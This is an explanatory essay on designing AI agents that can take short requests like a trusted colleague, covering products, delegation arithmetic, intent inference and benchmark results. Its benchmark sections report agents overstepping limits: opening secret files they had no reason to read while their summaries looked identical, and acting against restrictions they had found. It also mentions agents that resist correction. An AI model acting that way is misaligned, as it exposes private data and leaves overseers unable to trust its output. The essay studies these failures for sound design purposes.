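# What it would take to build an AI agent that works like a trusted colleague

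## What separates a colleague from a tool

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with software tools, in a loop, to complete a task. The model has learned from data to read text, and often images, and to produce text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself. It can only write a request, known as a tool call, which the surrounding software, called the harness, has to carry out. The harness returns the results to the model and supplies the rest of its context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier results the model works from. It also applies permissions, so an agent may be allowed to read a folder but not to delete anything in it. The loop ends when the model produces a final result or the harness stops it.

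Most people first used AI models as tool-style assistants that do one step per instruction and leave planning and checking to the user. Companies now sell agents that are meant to take a brief request, ask if something important is unclear, and return finished work without needing a correction at every step. The delegator is the person who gives the agent the work and answers for the result. Supervision time is the time the delegator spends specifying the task, answering questions, and checking and repairing the result. An agent that sounds very human is still a tool if it needs a lot of supervision time.

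Suppose a manager writes, "Get the churn report ready for Thursday's board meeting." Churn is the share of customers who leave over some period. The message gives a topic and a deadline but leaves out the format, the source of the data (the billing system and the sales database may well disagree), and a rule that board papers must not name customers. With a tool-style assistant, the manager has to plan the steps: export the data, ask for a calculation and then a chart, notice the customer names, ask for their removal, and put the document together. An analyst who had worked at the company for a year might be able to prepare the report from the message alone.

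### From single prompts to delegated work

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) outlines the development from prompts to agents. A prompt, the instruction a person types, works well for small, well-defined, immediate tasks, such as summarising an article. If the answer is wrong, the person rewords the prompt and tries again a few seconds later. For longer problems, designers began to chain prompts in a fixed sequence. This made multi-step work more reliable, but the plan stayed as the designer wrote it. With agents, methods such as ReAct, which combines reasoning with tool use, let the model choose its next step based on the result of the last one.

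Software development came first, partly because code has a structure that machines can verify. "Deep research" products followed. They search and read for a long time before writing a report. But when a result takes hours to arrive, trial and error with prompts is no longer practical, so users have to foresee ambiguities and edge cases before work begins.

The products that companies described as coworkers in 2026 grew out of this line. Anthropic already sold Claude Code, an agent for programmers, and noticed that customers were using it for almost everything else. On January 12 it released a version for office work that plans and executes tasks rather than waiting for step-by-step prompts, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026). Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), explains that a user gives Claude access to a folder, and Claude makes a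 plan, works through it and reports progress. The user can queue up further tasks in the meantime, which the post compared to "leaving messages for a coworker." The post also warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to and might misread an instruction, so users should supervise it by giving very clear guidance on such matters.

By late 2026, Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, carried the slogan "Say what, not how." Tasks can run on a schedule with the user's laptop closed, and any deletion needs the user's approval. Cowork has also merged into the ordinary Claude chat, which uses the extra abilities when a task needs them. Despite the slogan, the page's sample request for a weekly marketing summary still includes a fair amount of "how." It is about seventy words long and specifies the data sources, the contents of each slide, a 10% threshold for flagging changes and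 the folder to save in.

Microsoft's version arrived in March. Microsoft's announcement, *Copilot Cowork*, describes a product that turns a request into a plan with checkpoints, asks for clarification when needed, and shows recommended actions for approval before applying them. It draws on the user's email, meetings and files, and it incorporates the technology behind Anthropic's Cowork. The main difference at that point was the harness, which ran on the user's own machine in Anthropic's product and in the cloud in Microsoft's. Microsoft's Jared Spataro told Fortune (2026) that running in the cloud was "a feature, not a bug." When the product went on general sale in June, Microsoft promised "a completed result, not just a draft or a recommendation" in *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). Customers pay by usage, and the price of each task depends on the model, the context retrieved,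 the tool calls and the running time.

All of these agents worked for one person at a time, but a second group of products works for a team. In April, OpenAI introduced agents that a team builds once and then shares inside ChatGPT or the messaging service Slack (*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). Claude Tag followed in June. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), each Slack channel has one Claude that everyone in the channel can see, hand tasks to and redirect. It retains relevant information from the channel, so people don't have to explain the background each time, and it can schedule tasks for itself over hours or days. If administrators turn on the "ambient" setting, it also follows up on threads that have gone quiet. Administrators decide which tools and data it can use in each channel, and they can check a log of what it did and who asked.

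ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, went furthest in treating the agent as a member of staff. On December 3 it opened its Doubao "AI colleague" to all business customers of Feishu, its workplace app. According to the company's description, relayed in 上观新闻's *豆包工作向企业开放 “AI同事”，支持团队共用AI、协同开展工作* (2026), the agent has a name, a department and a direct superior, and joins the organisation only after approval. Team members assign it work in chats, documents and meetings. Proven working methods go into a memory shared across the organisation, and a responsible person confirms key actions. In *豆包工作 AI 同事发布*, 万户 (2026), a journalist at the technology outlet GeekPark, describes trying one for a few days. When asked for the status of an event that the whole department was preparing, the agent read several group chats and the related documents and tables, then listed the outstanding tasks. Nobody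 had to supply extra material or permissions.

At its Ignite conference, Microsoft (2026) began a limited release of a similar product called Autopilot, an always-on agent with its own identity and memory and a named manager.

钛媒体's *豆包开始卖AI同事* (2026) distinguishes an AI colleague from an assistant by who runs the task. With an assistant, a person starts, manages and delivers the work, while an AI colleague takes assignments from a team and carries them forward within its authorisation. Peter Weill and Stephanie Woerner of MIT, whose research appears in MIT Sloan's *How organizations can capture value from digital colleagues*, define a "digital colleague" as a system that collaborates with people on complex work. It can act autonomously, learns from its interactions, and seeks human approval for consequential decisions.

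Both accounts describe a role, but a product can be given a role and perform it badly. Giving an agent a department and a line manager establishes who answers for it, which matters when something goes wrong, but doesn't make its churn report more accurate. Adoption figures don't show whether an agent does its job well either. Microsoft reported that more than half of the Fortune 500 were using Copilot Cowork in June and nearly 80% by its autumn conference, but a company counts as a user whether its staff delegate whole projects or only organize their calendars with it.

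### What people write for a colleague and for an AI

How people hand over work is more telling. Petridis and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 16 professionals to brief a human colleague and an AI on the same project. The participants were software engineers, researchers and designers from a single institution, all experienced with coding agents or deep research tools. Each imagined being a manager with a new team member and picked a project that would take a few months, such as a gesture-driven musical instrument or a major home renovation. They had 20 minutes for each brief, and the researchers varied which came first. The AI was to be "competent," able to search the internet, run code and write documents, and built on the best models of the time (Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5). The researchers then interviewed the participants about the two briefs.

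The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words and those for the human 175. Both covered much the same topics: why the project mattered, its goals, milestones, when to check in, and open questions. They differed in how much they left the recipient to decide. For a person, participants wrote what the researchers call a compass, which gave the goal and left the person to work out how to reach it. These briefs were often phrased as an invitation ("would you be interested in..."). All 16 briefs for the AI specified the outputs in detail. One required a novelty score between 0 and 100, and another included a sample dialogue to set the style. Half listed the sources to consult, down to the particular city departments that hold building rules. About half set conditions under which the AI had to stop and report, such as waiting for approval of its search criteria before it began a literature review.

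Participants wrote longer briefs for an AI mainly because of how they expected it to handle gaps in the instructions. They assumed a human colleague would infer what they meant, whereas an AI would follow the instructions literally. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would set up something powerful but burdensome to maintain, where a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Participants also expected the AI to "steamroll" ahead in one direction when it should pause. They added background because they assumed the AI lacked what a hired expert would know, and they saw no reason to be brief because they assumed a long brief wouldn't burden it. One participant who had imposed daily check-ins then had to add that the AI should otherwise feel free to explore, which nobody thought a human needed to be told.

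A sample of sixteen people can show a pattern and the reasoning behind it. The difference in length is probably real for people like these. Individual briefs varied a lot (the standard deviations were 220 and 132 words), but the 171-word gap would be roughly 2.7 standard errors even if the lengths of a person's two briefs were unrelated. The sample can't show how common the habit is among ordinary office workers, who have less experience with agents and may write less or trust them more.

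A more serious limit is that nobody tested the briefs on an AI. The study records what people believed AI needed, based on their work with models that are now several generations old. We can't tell from the study whether such detailed instructions were necessary or were a habit left over from weaker systems, in which case half the words might have produced the same work. Distrust also doesn't explain the whole gap, since people wrote more partly because an AI doesn't tire of reading.

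Still, the extra writing takes the delegator time before any work starts, whether or not it was needed. The participants wanted an agent that would think critically at the outset, with some pushback on unclear requests, but also have an AI's speed and capacity for large amounts of material. They were also glad not to have to motivate it as they would a person.

### When delegation pays

Handing over a task makes sense when it takes less of the delegator's time than doing it. Written out, delegation pays when

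specifying + answering + checking + (chance of rejection × repair time) < time to do the work oneself.

Only the delegator's time counts, so the hours an agent works in the background don't matter provided the result arrives before the deadline. The chance of rejection is how often the delegator finds the work unacceptable, and repair time is how long the delegator then takes to fix it.

Suppose the churn report would take the manager two hours, and consider two ways of handing it over, with figures invented for illustration. Under light supervision the manager spends 10 minutes on the request, 5 answering a question and 20 checking the result. Three reports in ten are unacceptable and take 90 minutes to fix:

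10 + 5 + 20 + 0.3 × 90 = 62 minutes.

Under step-by-step supervision the manager writes detailed instructions, approves each stage and reads everything. Only one report in ten now fails, and it takes less time to fix because the faults surface early:

40 + 30 + 30 + 0.1 × 60 = 106 minutes.

Both kinds of supervision took less than 120 minutes, but close supervision only barely did. It cut the rejection rate by two thirds and still took 44 minutes more than light supervision, because the manager spends the extra time on every report, including the nine in ten that turn out fine. With these figures, light supervision would take less time until nearly 80% of reports were unacceptable.

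Delegators also notice how much the results vary around the average, however. Under light supervision, the manager spends 35 minutes when the report is good and 125 when it isn't, which is slightly longer than doing the job alone would have taken. Someone whose first two attempts fall in the bad 30% may reasonably conclude that the agent is useless. Delegating a half-hour job also makes no sense if briefing the agent, answering its questions and checking its work take 35 minutes, however good the agent is, which is one reason the case for delegation is stronger for long tasks.

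The condition also leaves out money and, more importantly, mistakes that the delegator fails to catch. If a report passes a 20-minute check and reaches the board with last year's figures in it, it doesn't count as a rejection. If light supervision lets through one more serious error in every 20 reports than close supervision does, its 44-minute advantage per report disappears once such an error takes up about 15 hours of somebody's time. An error in a board paper could easily take up that much, so light supervision saves time overall only if the short check is good at catching serious errors.

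*How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes a product marketer, Hema Thanki, who asked Claude in one sentence to turn a long Slack discussion into a document for customers. The first draft took about two minutes, but the finished version took about 45 minutes and four attempts. In between, Thanki asked whether everything in it was correct, supplied two official sources, and noticed that part of the discussion had been missing, which had skewed the framing. A faster model would hardly have helped, because producing the text took only a small share of the time.

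In another case, Steph Soderborg of the product operations team asked Claude for every problem that enterprise customers had reported in the past week. Claude returned 37 issues after roughly 50 minutes, then found 15 more when told to check its work. Soderborg estimated that the job would have taken a person at least a week, so delegating it saved a lot of time, but the first list was well short of complete, and this emerged only after a further request. A vendor chose these examples from its own staff, so they are weak evidence of typical results and are useful mainly because they include the corrections.

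Each ability that an agent needs in order to work like a colleague lowers particular terms in the condition.

| Ability | Terms it lowers | In the churn report |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a short request | Specifying, chance of rejection | Follows the format of the last board paper |
| Choosing when to ask | Answering, chance of rejection | Asks which data source to use, and nothing about fonts |
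| Keeping within granted authority | Answering (fewer approvals), repair time | Saves a draft for the manager and sends nothing to the board |
| Finishing long work | Chance of rejection, repair time | Reruns the totals after a correction to the data |
| Remembering the workplace | Specifying and answering, from the second task on | Leaves out customer names because the manager explained the rule last quarter |
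| Reporting honestly | Checking, repair time | States which figures it could not reconcile |

Reducing one term can increase another. An agent that never asks questions eliminates the time spent answering them but has more of its work rejected, and one that seeks approval for every step does the reverse. Memory is unusual because its benefit grows over time. Molly Villagra, a lawyer at Anthropic, told Claude once to try to verify its own queries before raising them, and Todorova recounts that the correction became a standing instruction for all later reviews. Authority is the hardest of the six to express in minutes. If the agent emails the board a report with customers' names in it, the manager can correct the document but can't undo the disclosure, which no estimate of repair time includes.

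## Working out what a short request means

The less someone writes in a request, the more the agent has to fill in. Researchers call a request underspecified when its goal, context or constraints are unclear or unstated. This is true of all three in the manager's one-line message about the churn report. The goal is the result the person wants, including its form and what counts as finished. The context is whatever the agent needs to know to produce that result, such as which data to use and which months to cover. The constraints are limits on what the agent may do and what the result may contain.

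Each kind of information can be ambiguous, meaning the words allow several reasonable readings, or missing, meaning the words don't address it at all.

| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get the churn report ready" could mean slides or a memo | "The board is discussing churn on Thursday" names nothing to produce |
| Context | "Use our customer data" fits both the billing system and the sales database | The message mentions no data source |
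| Constraint | "Be careful with customer details" may or may not rule out names | The message never mentions the rule against naming customers |

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar scheme by noting which gaps made agents fail at 33 simulated office tasks. They noticed that a vague detail can do more harm than a missing one. When a request mentioned "the file," agents often picked one and carried on confidently, whereas a missing detail gave them a chance to notice the problem and ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in server administration, where agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the request left the target unclear.

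It also matters where the missing information is. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) separates what an agent can find in its surroundings from what only the user knows. An agent can look up last quarter's churn report in a shared folder, but it can't find out by searching that the manager decided this morning to leave out a product line. Some information falls between these two cases. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of requests to coding agents, found that the most useful things to specify are the desired behaviour in a bug report and the motivation in a feature request. An agent can ask for either, but it can also often infer them from the existing code.

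### Weighing the possible meanings

Suppose the agent has narrowed the churn report down to two possibilities, a slide deck or a written memo. Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh them:

P(intent | request, context) ∝ P(request | intent) × P(intent | context)

The left side is the probability that the manager wants a particular thing, given the words of the request and its context. The middle term, the likelihood, is how often someone who wanted that thing would phrase the request this way. The last term, the prior, is how probable it was that the manager wanted that thing before the agent read the words. The agent multiplies the two terms for each possible intent and scales the results so they add up to one. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the rule to agents that give each other instructions. The receiving agent considers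 what it would have said for each goal and uses that to infer the goal behind the instruction it received.

Say that managers at this company want slides for the board 70% of the time and a memo 30% of the time. They use the word "report" for slides 40% of the time and for memos 90% of the time. (The figures are invented.) Then:

slides: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

memo: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

Dividing each by the total of 0.55 gives 51% for slides and 49% for a memo. The word "report" has removed nearly all of the initial lead for slides, so the agent has little reason to prefer either.

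The agent now searches the shared folder and finds that last quarter's churn report was a slide deck. It would expect to find a deck 90% of the time if the manager wants slides this quarter, and 20% of the time if the manager wants a memo.

slides: 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.252

memo: 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.054

The agent now estimates an 82% chance that the request means slides, and it has not disturbed anyone to find out. Whether 82% is enough to start work depends on how bad a wrong guess would be compared with interrupting someone to ask.

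The calculation treats the word "report" and last quarter's deck as independent evidence, but they may be related. If the deck's title slide says "Churn Report", the manager could well be repeating that title. In that case, the word is no longer evidence against slides, and the 82% probability of slides is too low. A good agent would read the deck, because its contents are also evidence of what the manager wants.

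*IntPro* (2026) describes a system that learns when to do this kind of search. If the current situation makes the intent clear, the system answers directly. Otherwise it drafts several guesses about what the user is trying to do and searches the user's history for records that match them. People's actions are also evidence of what they want. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) combines two traditions in cognitive science, inferring people's goals from their actions and inferring what speakers mean from their choice of words. If the manager had opened the slide template a minute before sending the message, an agent with access to that fact should give it some weight.

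Bayes' rule only divides probability among the intents on the list. If the manager wanted a spreadsheet, which isn't on the list, the agent would still be 82% confident in slides. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) identifies this as the main limit of the older Bayesian systems, which could not handle open-ended requests because people had to write out the possible goals in advance. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), a language model estimates how likely an instruction would be under each candidate plan, so nobody has to specify how people phrase things, but the right plan must still be among the candidates.

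### Assistance games

Bayes' rule covers a single inference. To describe a whole collaboration, researchers use assistance games, mathematical models in which a person and an agent work towards a shared goal that only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits Fern and colleagues with introducing them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gave them the form and the alternative name that much of the later work uses.

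In that form, the person and the agent share one reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the agent (or "robot"), and θ is what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the agent starts with only a probability for each value θ might take and updates those probabilities as it watches the person act. Both choose actions to maximize the total reward over time.

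For the churn report, θ would cover the format, the data source and the rule about names. The agent is rewarded for producing the report the manager wants, whatever the message said, so it has a reason to look in the shared folder or ask. The manager also has a reason to write an informative message, and nobody has to program either behaviour separately. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this kind in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their solutions, the simulated human chose actions that taught the robot about the goal, and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

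*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the person's best move also depends on what the agent currently believes. This is consistent with the study by Petridis and colleagues, in which participants wrote longer briefs for an AI.

Solving these games exactly takes a lot of computation. Earlier methods had to consider a number of actions that grew exponentially with the number of possible goals. Malik and colleagues removed an exponential factor from the computation required, and *AssistanceZero* used approximate methods to handle about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in its test environment. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that a different problem arises when one agent serves people with different aims, because some of them may gain by misrepresenting what they want. An agent shared by a team could face this problem whenever two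 departments want the churn figures to support different conclusions.

The main objection is that the agent may have the wrong model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. It needs such a model to learn θ, and the standard ones assume that people choose the best option, or at least choose better options more often. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the real relationship is much more complex, so the agent's conclusions may be unsound. For example, a manager in a hurry might leave an important data check out of a request, and an agent that assumes the request was worded carefully would conclude that the check is unimportant. The agent can't solve this problem by preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues.

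The damage this does depends on how wrong the model is. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a poor model of behaviour led to large errors about what people wanted, and a better model reduced them. An agent that is confident in a bad model is more worrying, because it may see no reason to accept correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines this case by dropping the assumption that the agent has the right form of reward function. Assistance games are a good account of why an agent should stay uncertain and keep learning, but they don't make it safe for a product to rely on the agent to infer important limits.

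### What agents do when information is missing

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how each kind of gap affects agents. The researchers adapted 48 tasks, including transcribing audio, setting directory permissions and scheduling meetings, from two existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Each task had seven versions, one with full information and six with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times on each pairing of five models with four harnesses, 20,160 runs in total.

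Completion and compliance were scored separately, and an agent needed both to succeed. Completion means producing the required result by the required steps, and compliance means respecting the task's constraints. All seven versions were scored against the constraints from the full version, whether or not the agent had seen them.

| Information given | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs in which the agent asked |
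|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Without a clear goal, most agents stayed within the rules but didn't finish the task. Unclear context had a similar effect and also led to a lot of searching, with agents using about 69% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than with full information. When constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with full instructions, but every run that finished had broken a rule.

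An unstated constraint is the most dangerous gap in a short request. A delegator who leaves out the goal gets no report, or the wrong one, and notices straight away, but one who leaves out a constraint gets a report that looks fine. In one task, agents had to summarize website access logs. One model wrote byte-for-byte identical summaries in twelve runs, although in some of them it had opened secret material it had no legitimate reason to read, so a manager who checked only the summary could not have detected the problem.

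Bayes' rule helps explain why agents miss constraints that a request doesn't mention. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the company bans customer names from board papers. If there is a ban, managers leave it out of 90% of their requests because everyone already knows about it. If there isn't, they never mention one. After reading a request that doesn't mention names, the agent should put the chance of a ban at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or 47%, which is only slightly lower than before. An agent that assumes names are allowed is ignoring that 47% chance, and it needs evidence from outside the request to find out whether there is a ban.

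Agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 4.9% when constraints were missing. Nobody answered these questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how answers would have affected success. For each run in which the agent asked, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. This raised the estimated success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, and from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing.

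Agents rarely asked about missing constraints, though the answers would have been useful. When they did ask, their estimated success rate was about 65%. An agent has an obvious reason to ask when it doesn't know what to produce, but not when it can already see how to finish.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A product team can therefore change this behaviour without waiting for a better model.

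### How well the result holds up

The test can fairly be criticized for scoring agents on rules nobody had told them, and the instructions for the meeting task also encouraged a violation. The full version of that task prohibited opening certain protected files, and the tool descriptions warned that these exposed private data. The version with missing constraints left out the warnings and included the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." A new employee with those instructions might well have opened the files too. The 4.7% compliance figure therefore partly reflects that encouragement, and it doesn't measure how often agents follow unwritten rules in real offices. This criticism applies less to the completion figure. Agents could break the rules and still finish, so a finished task is no evidence that the agent respected them.

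Agents got no replies to their questions, so one that sensibly stopped to ask what the goal was counted as a failure. The 12.5% figure therefore understates how well agents handle missing goals. But the estimates of how much replies would help assume that every answer supplied all the missing information, and ignore any violations the agent committed before it asked. Real conversations would probably recover less.

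Huang and colleagues also stopped every run after 300 seconds, but this had little effect on success rates. Excluding the runs that hit the limit raises success from 76.5% to 79.2% with full information and from 12.5% to 13.2% with the goal missing. Success stays at zero with constraints missing.

Pu and colleagues' results look different because they mostly used "constraint" to mean a threshold or filter that the task needs, such as what makes someone a "top" customer. When their agents could question a simulated user, they recovered missing constraints about as well as missing goals. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate over three attempts rose by 31 percentage points when it could ask about missing goals and by 41 when it could ask about missing constraints. An agent can't list the top customers without knowing what "top" means, so it will notice if that is missing. It could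 more easily miss a rule against opening the customers' payment records, because it can make the list without knowing the rule.

A more serious limitation is that the five models, which came from the DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 families, did not include the strongest of late 2026. *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested some of those on simulated consulting projects, with staff who answered questions. A score of 0 meant leaving the customer's system unchanged, and 1 meant matching an expert's solution. The three best models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored between 0.73 and 0.82 when they had all the facts. When they had to discover the rules and constraints for themselves, their scores fell by an average of 0.28. Making the request vague or even misdirected lowered their scores by only a further 0.04, though the margin of error allows for a loss of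 up to 0.14.

The leading models handled misdirected requests fairly well, although the researchers had expected these to be the main obstacle. In one project, a vice president at a drilling company asked for a daily summary email and a chat box, when the real problem was a set of disputed claims in a system that the vice president had put off limits. Part of the 0.28 is a penalty the benchmark applies for each question, and the models asked roughly twice as many questions when the constraints were missing. But even before that penalty, the scores for the systems they delivered fell from 0.81–0.90 to 0.63–0.80. So the pattern also holds, in a milder form, for stronger models that get answers.

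Agents may also be asking the wrong questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of information-seeking tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked a total of 609 questions. Only 24% of these were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about requirements the user had already stated.

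### Access to context and default constraints

To work out what a short request means, an agent needs access to the earlier versions of the work, the people who will receive it and the rules that apply, and it has to use that access. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 phone tasks in which the agent could discover every unstated requirement by looking around. For example, someone who wants to share a pair of earbuds with a colleague needs the phone to play the full sound in each ear. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of tasks, and agents often failed because they acted without looking. The researchers made the tasks hard by keeping only those that at least one leading model had failed.

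However, an agent can find a rule and still fail to apply it. Li, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *BARC-Bench*, gave agents 110 ordinary office requests, each with a boundary that the request didn't mention. In one, a manager wants to book a meeting about putting an employee on a performance plan, and the whole company can see the calendar. The agent should book the meeting under a neutral title. GPT-6 Astra avoided any violation in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 37.3%. The researchers had picked tasks that tripped up an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so these rates are a poor guide to performance in ordinary office work. GPT-6 Astra failed on 30 tasks. In 15 of them, it found the relevant restriction and then acted against it, and it failed to find the decisive record in only one.

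Context access therefore needs to come with default constraints, a short list of rules that the harness supplies with every task, whether or not the delegator thinks to mention them. For the churn report, these might be:

- Save work as a draft and send nothing.
- Keep customer names out of anything that leaves the team.
- Open only the records the task needs.
- Leave the source data unchanged.

The organisation writes its list of rules once, which takes people far less time than repeating them in every request. The delegator can lift a rule for a particular task. The harness should present the relevant rule again just before an action that might break it.

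The model's own sense of what is appropriate can't reliably replace the list. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default, but that performance on underspecified prompts was twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changed. An agent that follows an unwritten rule today may therefore stop following it after the next upgrade. The paper also found that spelling out every requirement doesn't reliably help, because models struggle to follow many instructions at once and the instructions can conflict. The list should therefore be short and contain the rules whose violation would be hardest to notice or undo.

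A test of such a product should leave the constraints out of the request and measure compliance separately from completion. A reasonable minimum is the 98.7% compliance that agents reached in AM-Bench when the instructions included the rules. Even at that rate, a manager who delegates five tasks a week would see a broken rule about every 15 weeks. That may be tolerable for a misplaced draft but not for customer records or passwords, so the harness should block access to those unless the task requires it.

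## Deciding when to ask a question

After finding last quarter's slides, the agent preparing the churn report put the chance that the manager wanted slides again at 82%. To choose between starting on them and checking with the manager first, it can use a simple rule from decision theory: ask when

expected loss from acting on the best guess − expected loss after an answer > cost of the interruption.

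The value of information is how much an answer would reduce losses on average, before subtracting the burden of asking. Suppose there is an 18% chance that slides are the wrong format, and the wrong format would mean 60 minutes of rework for the manager. The expected loss from starting on slides is 18% of 60 minutes, or about 11 minutes, and a clear answer would eliminate it. If reading the question, replying and getting back to other work would take the manager 5 minutes, the agent should ask. If the manager is in the middle of something difficult and the interruption would take up 15 minutes, the agent should go ahead with slides.

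A much smaller risk can justify a question if the loss is large enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a table in the report would leak confidential information, and that dealing with a leak would take 2,400 minutes, a full working week. An answer that removes this risk saves 24 minutes on average, so the agent should ask even when an interruption takes 15.

The agent was also right to look in the shared folder before considering whether to ask. Before it found the old slides, it had a 49% chance of choosing the wrong format, and an answer would have been worth 29 minutes. The search reduced the value of an answer by almost two thirds without taking any of the manager's time.

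### Thresholds for acting and asking

The theory of information value dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this thinking to everyday software in 1999. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* considers programs in which either the person or the software can take the next step. Its example is LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened an email, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

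To choose between these, LookOut compared their expected utilities. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, then

expected utility of acting = p × (utility of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when the user doesn't).

The formulas for doing nothing and for asking have the same form. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action and worse than doing what the user wanted. This produces two thresholds. The software should do nothing below the lower one, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

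An agent with a delegated task has already been told to act, so the upper threshold matters most. For the churn report, the agent should go ahead without asking when its confidence exceeds 1 − (time lost to asking ÷ time lost to rework). That threshold is 92% for a 5-minute question and 75% for a 15-minute one, so at 82% confidence the agent should ask if the question would take 5 minutes but go ahead if it would take 15. The lower threshold still applies to actions nobody requested, such as sending the sales team a copy.

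Horvitz expected the thresholds to depend on the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is worse then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is worse. LookOut also waited before offering help, because users wanted time to read a message first and needed more time for longer ones. If the user didn't reply to its question, it withdrew after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want the service.

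LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent unsure whether the user wants slides or a memo could prepare the charts, which either format would need.

### What the rule assumes

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 82% of the guesses an agent makes with 82% confidence should be right. An agent that is right 82% of the time but estimates 95% would value the answer about the format at 3 minutes and skip a 5-minute question it should have asked. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) had models state their confidence as they worked. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the benchmark and the prompt. These figures describe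 GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions, and it might judge the meaning of a request better, but they give little reason to trust a model's raw estimates.

The rule also works only if someone can answer in time. The manager may not know which database is correct, or may reply after the deadline. If an interruption takes 5 minutes whether or not it produces a useful answer, the question about the format is worth asking only if the chance of a useful answer is above 46%.

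Finally, the agent has to estimate the losses. It can make a reasonable guess about an hour of reformatting, but rare disasters are much harder to estimate. If the chance of a leak is 0.1% rather than 1%, removing the risk is worth 2.4 minutes instead of 24, and the agent shouldn't ask. An agent probably can't tell these two probabilities apart, so a default rule against including customer names is safer than expecting it to calculate when to ask about them.

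### How much answers help

LHAW, a benchmark that Pu and colleagues published in February 2026, measures what agents gain from asking questions on long tasks. It starts with complete instructions from three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company), SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) and MCP-Atlas (the use of many different software tools). A language model splits each set of instructions into pieces of information and scores each piece for how badly the task needs it (criticality) and how easily an agent could guess it (guessability). The pieces with the highest criticality × (1 − guessability) are the best to remove. The published tasks have one or two pieces removed.

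The researchers then checked whether each deletion mattered by running agents on the incomplete task several times. They classed a deletion as critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded and the results varied, and benign if agents reliably succeeded. They discarded cases in which the deletion created a different but valid task. For example, removing the age range from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves "find all users", which an agent can complete without asking anything. This left 285 tasks.

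Agents could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions. It answered questions about the deleted information and told the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. The researchers divided the improvement in the score by the number of questions to get the gain per question.

The MCP-Atlas results are the easiest to interpret because each incomplete task corresponds to a different original task. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3).

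| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, with questions | Runs in which it asked | Gain per question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
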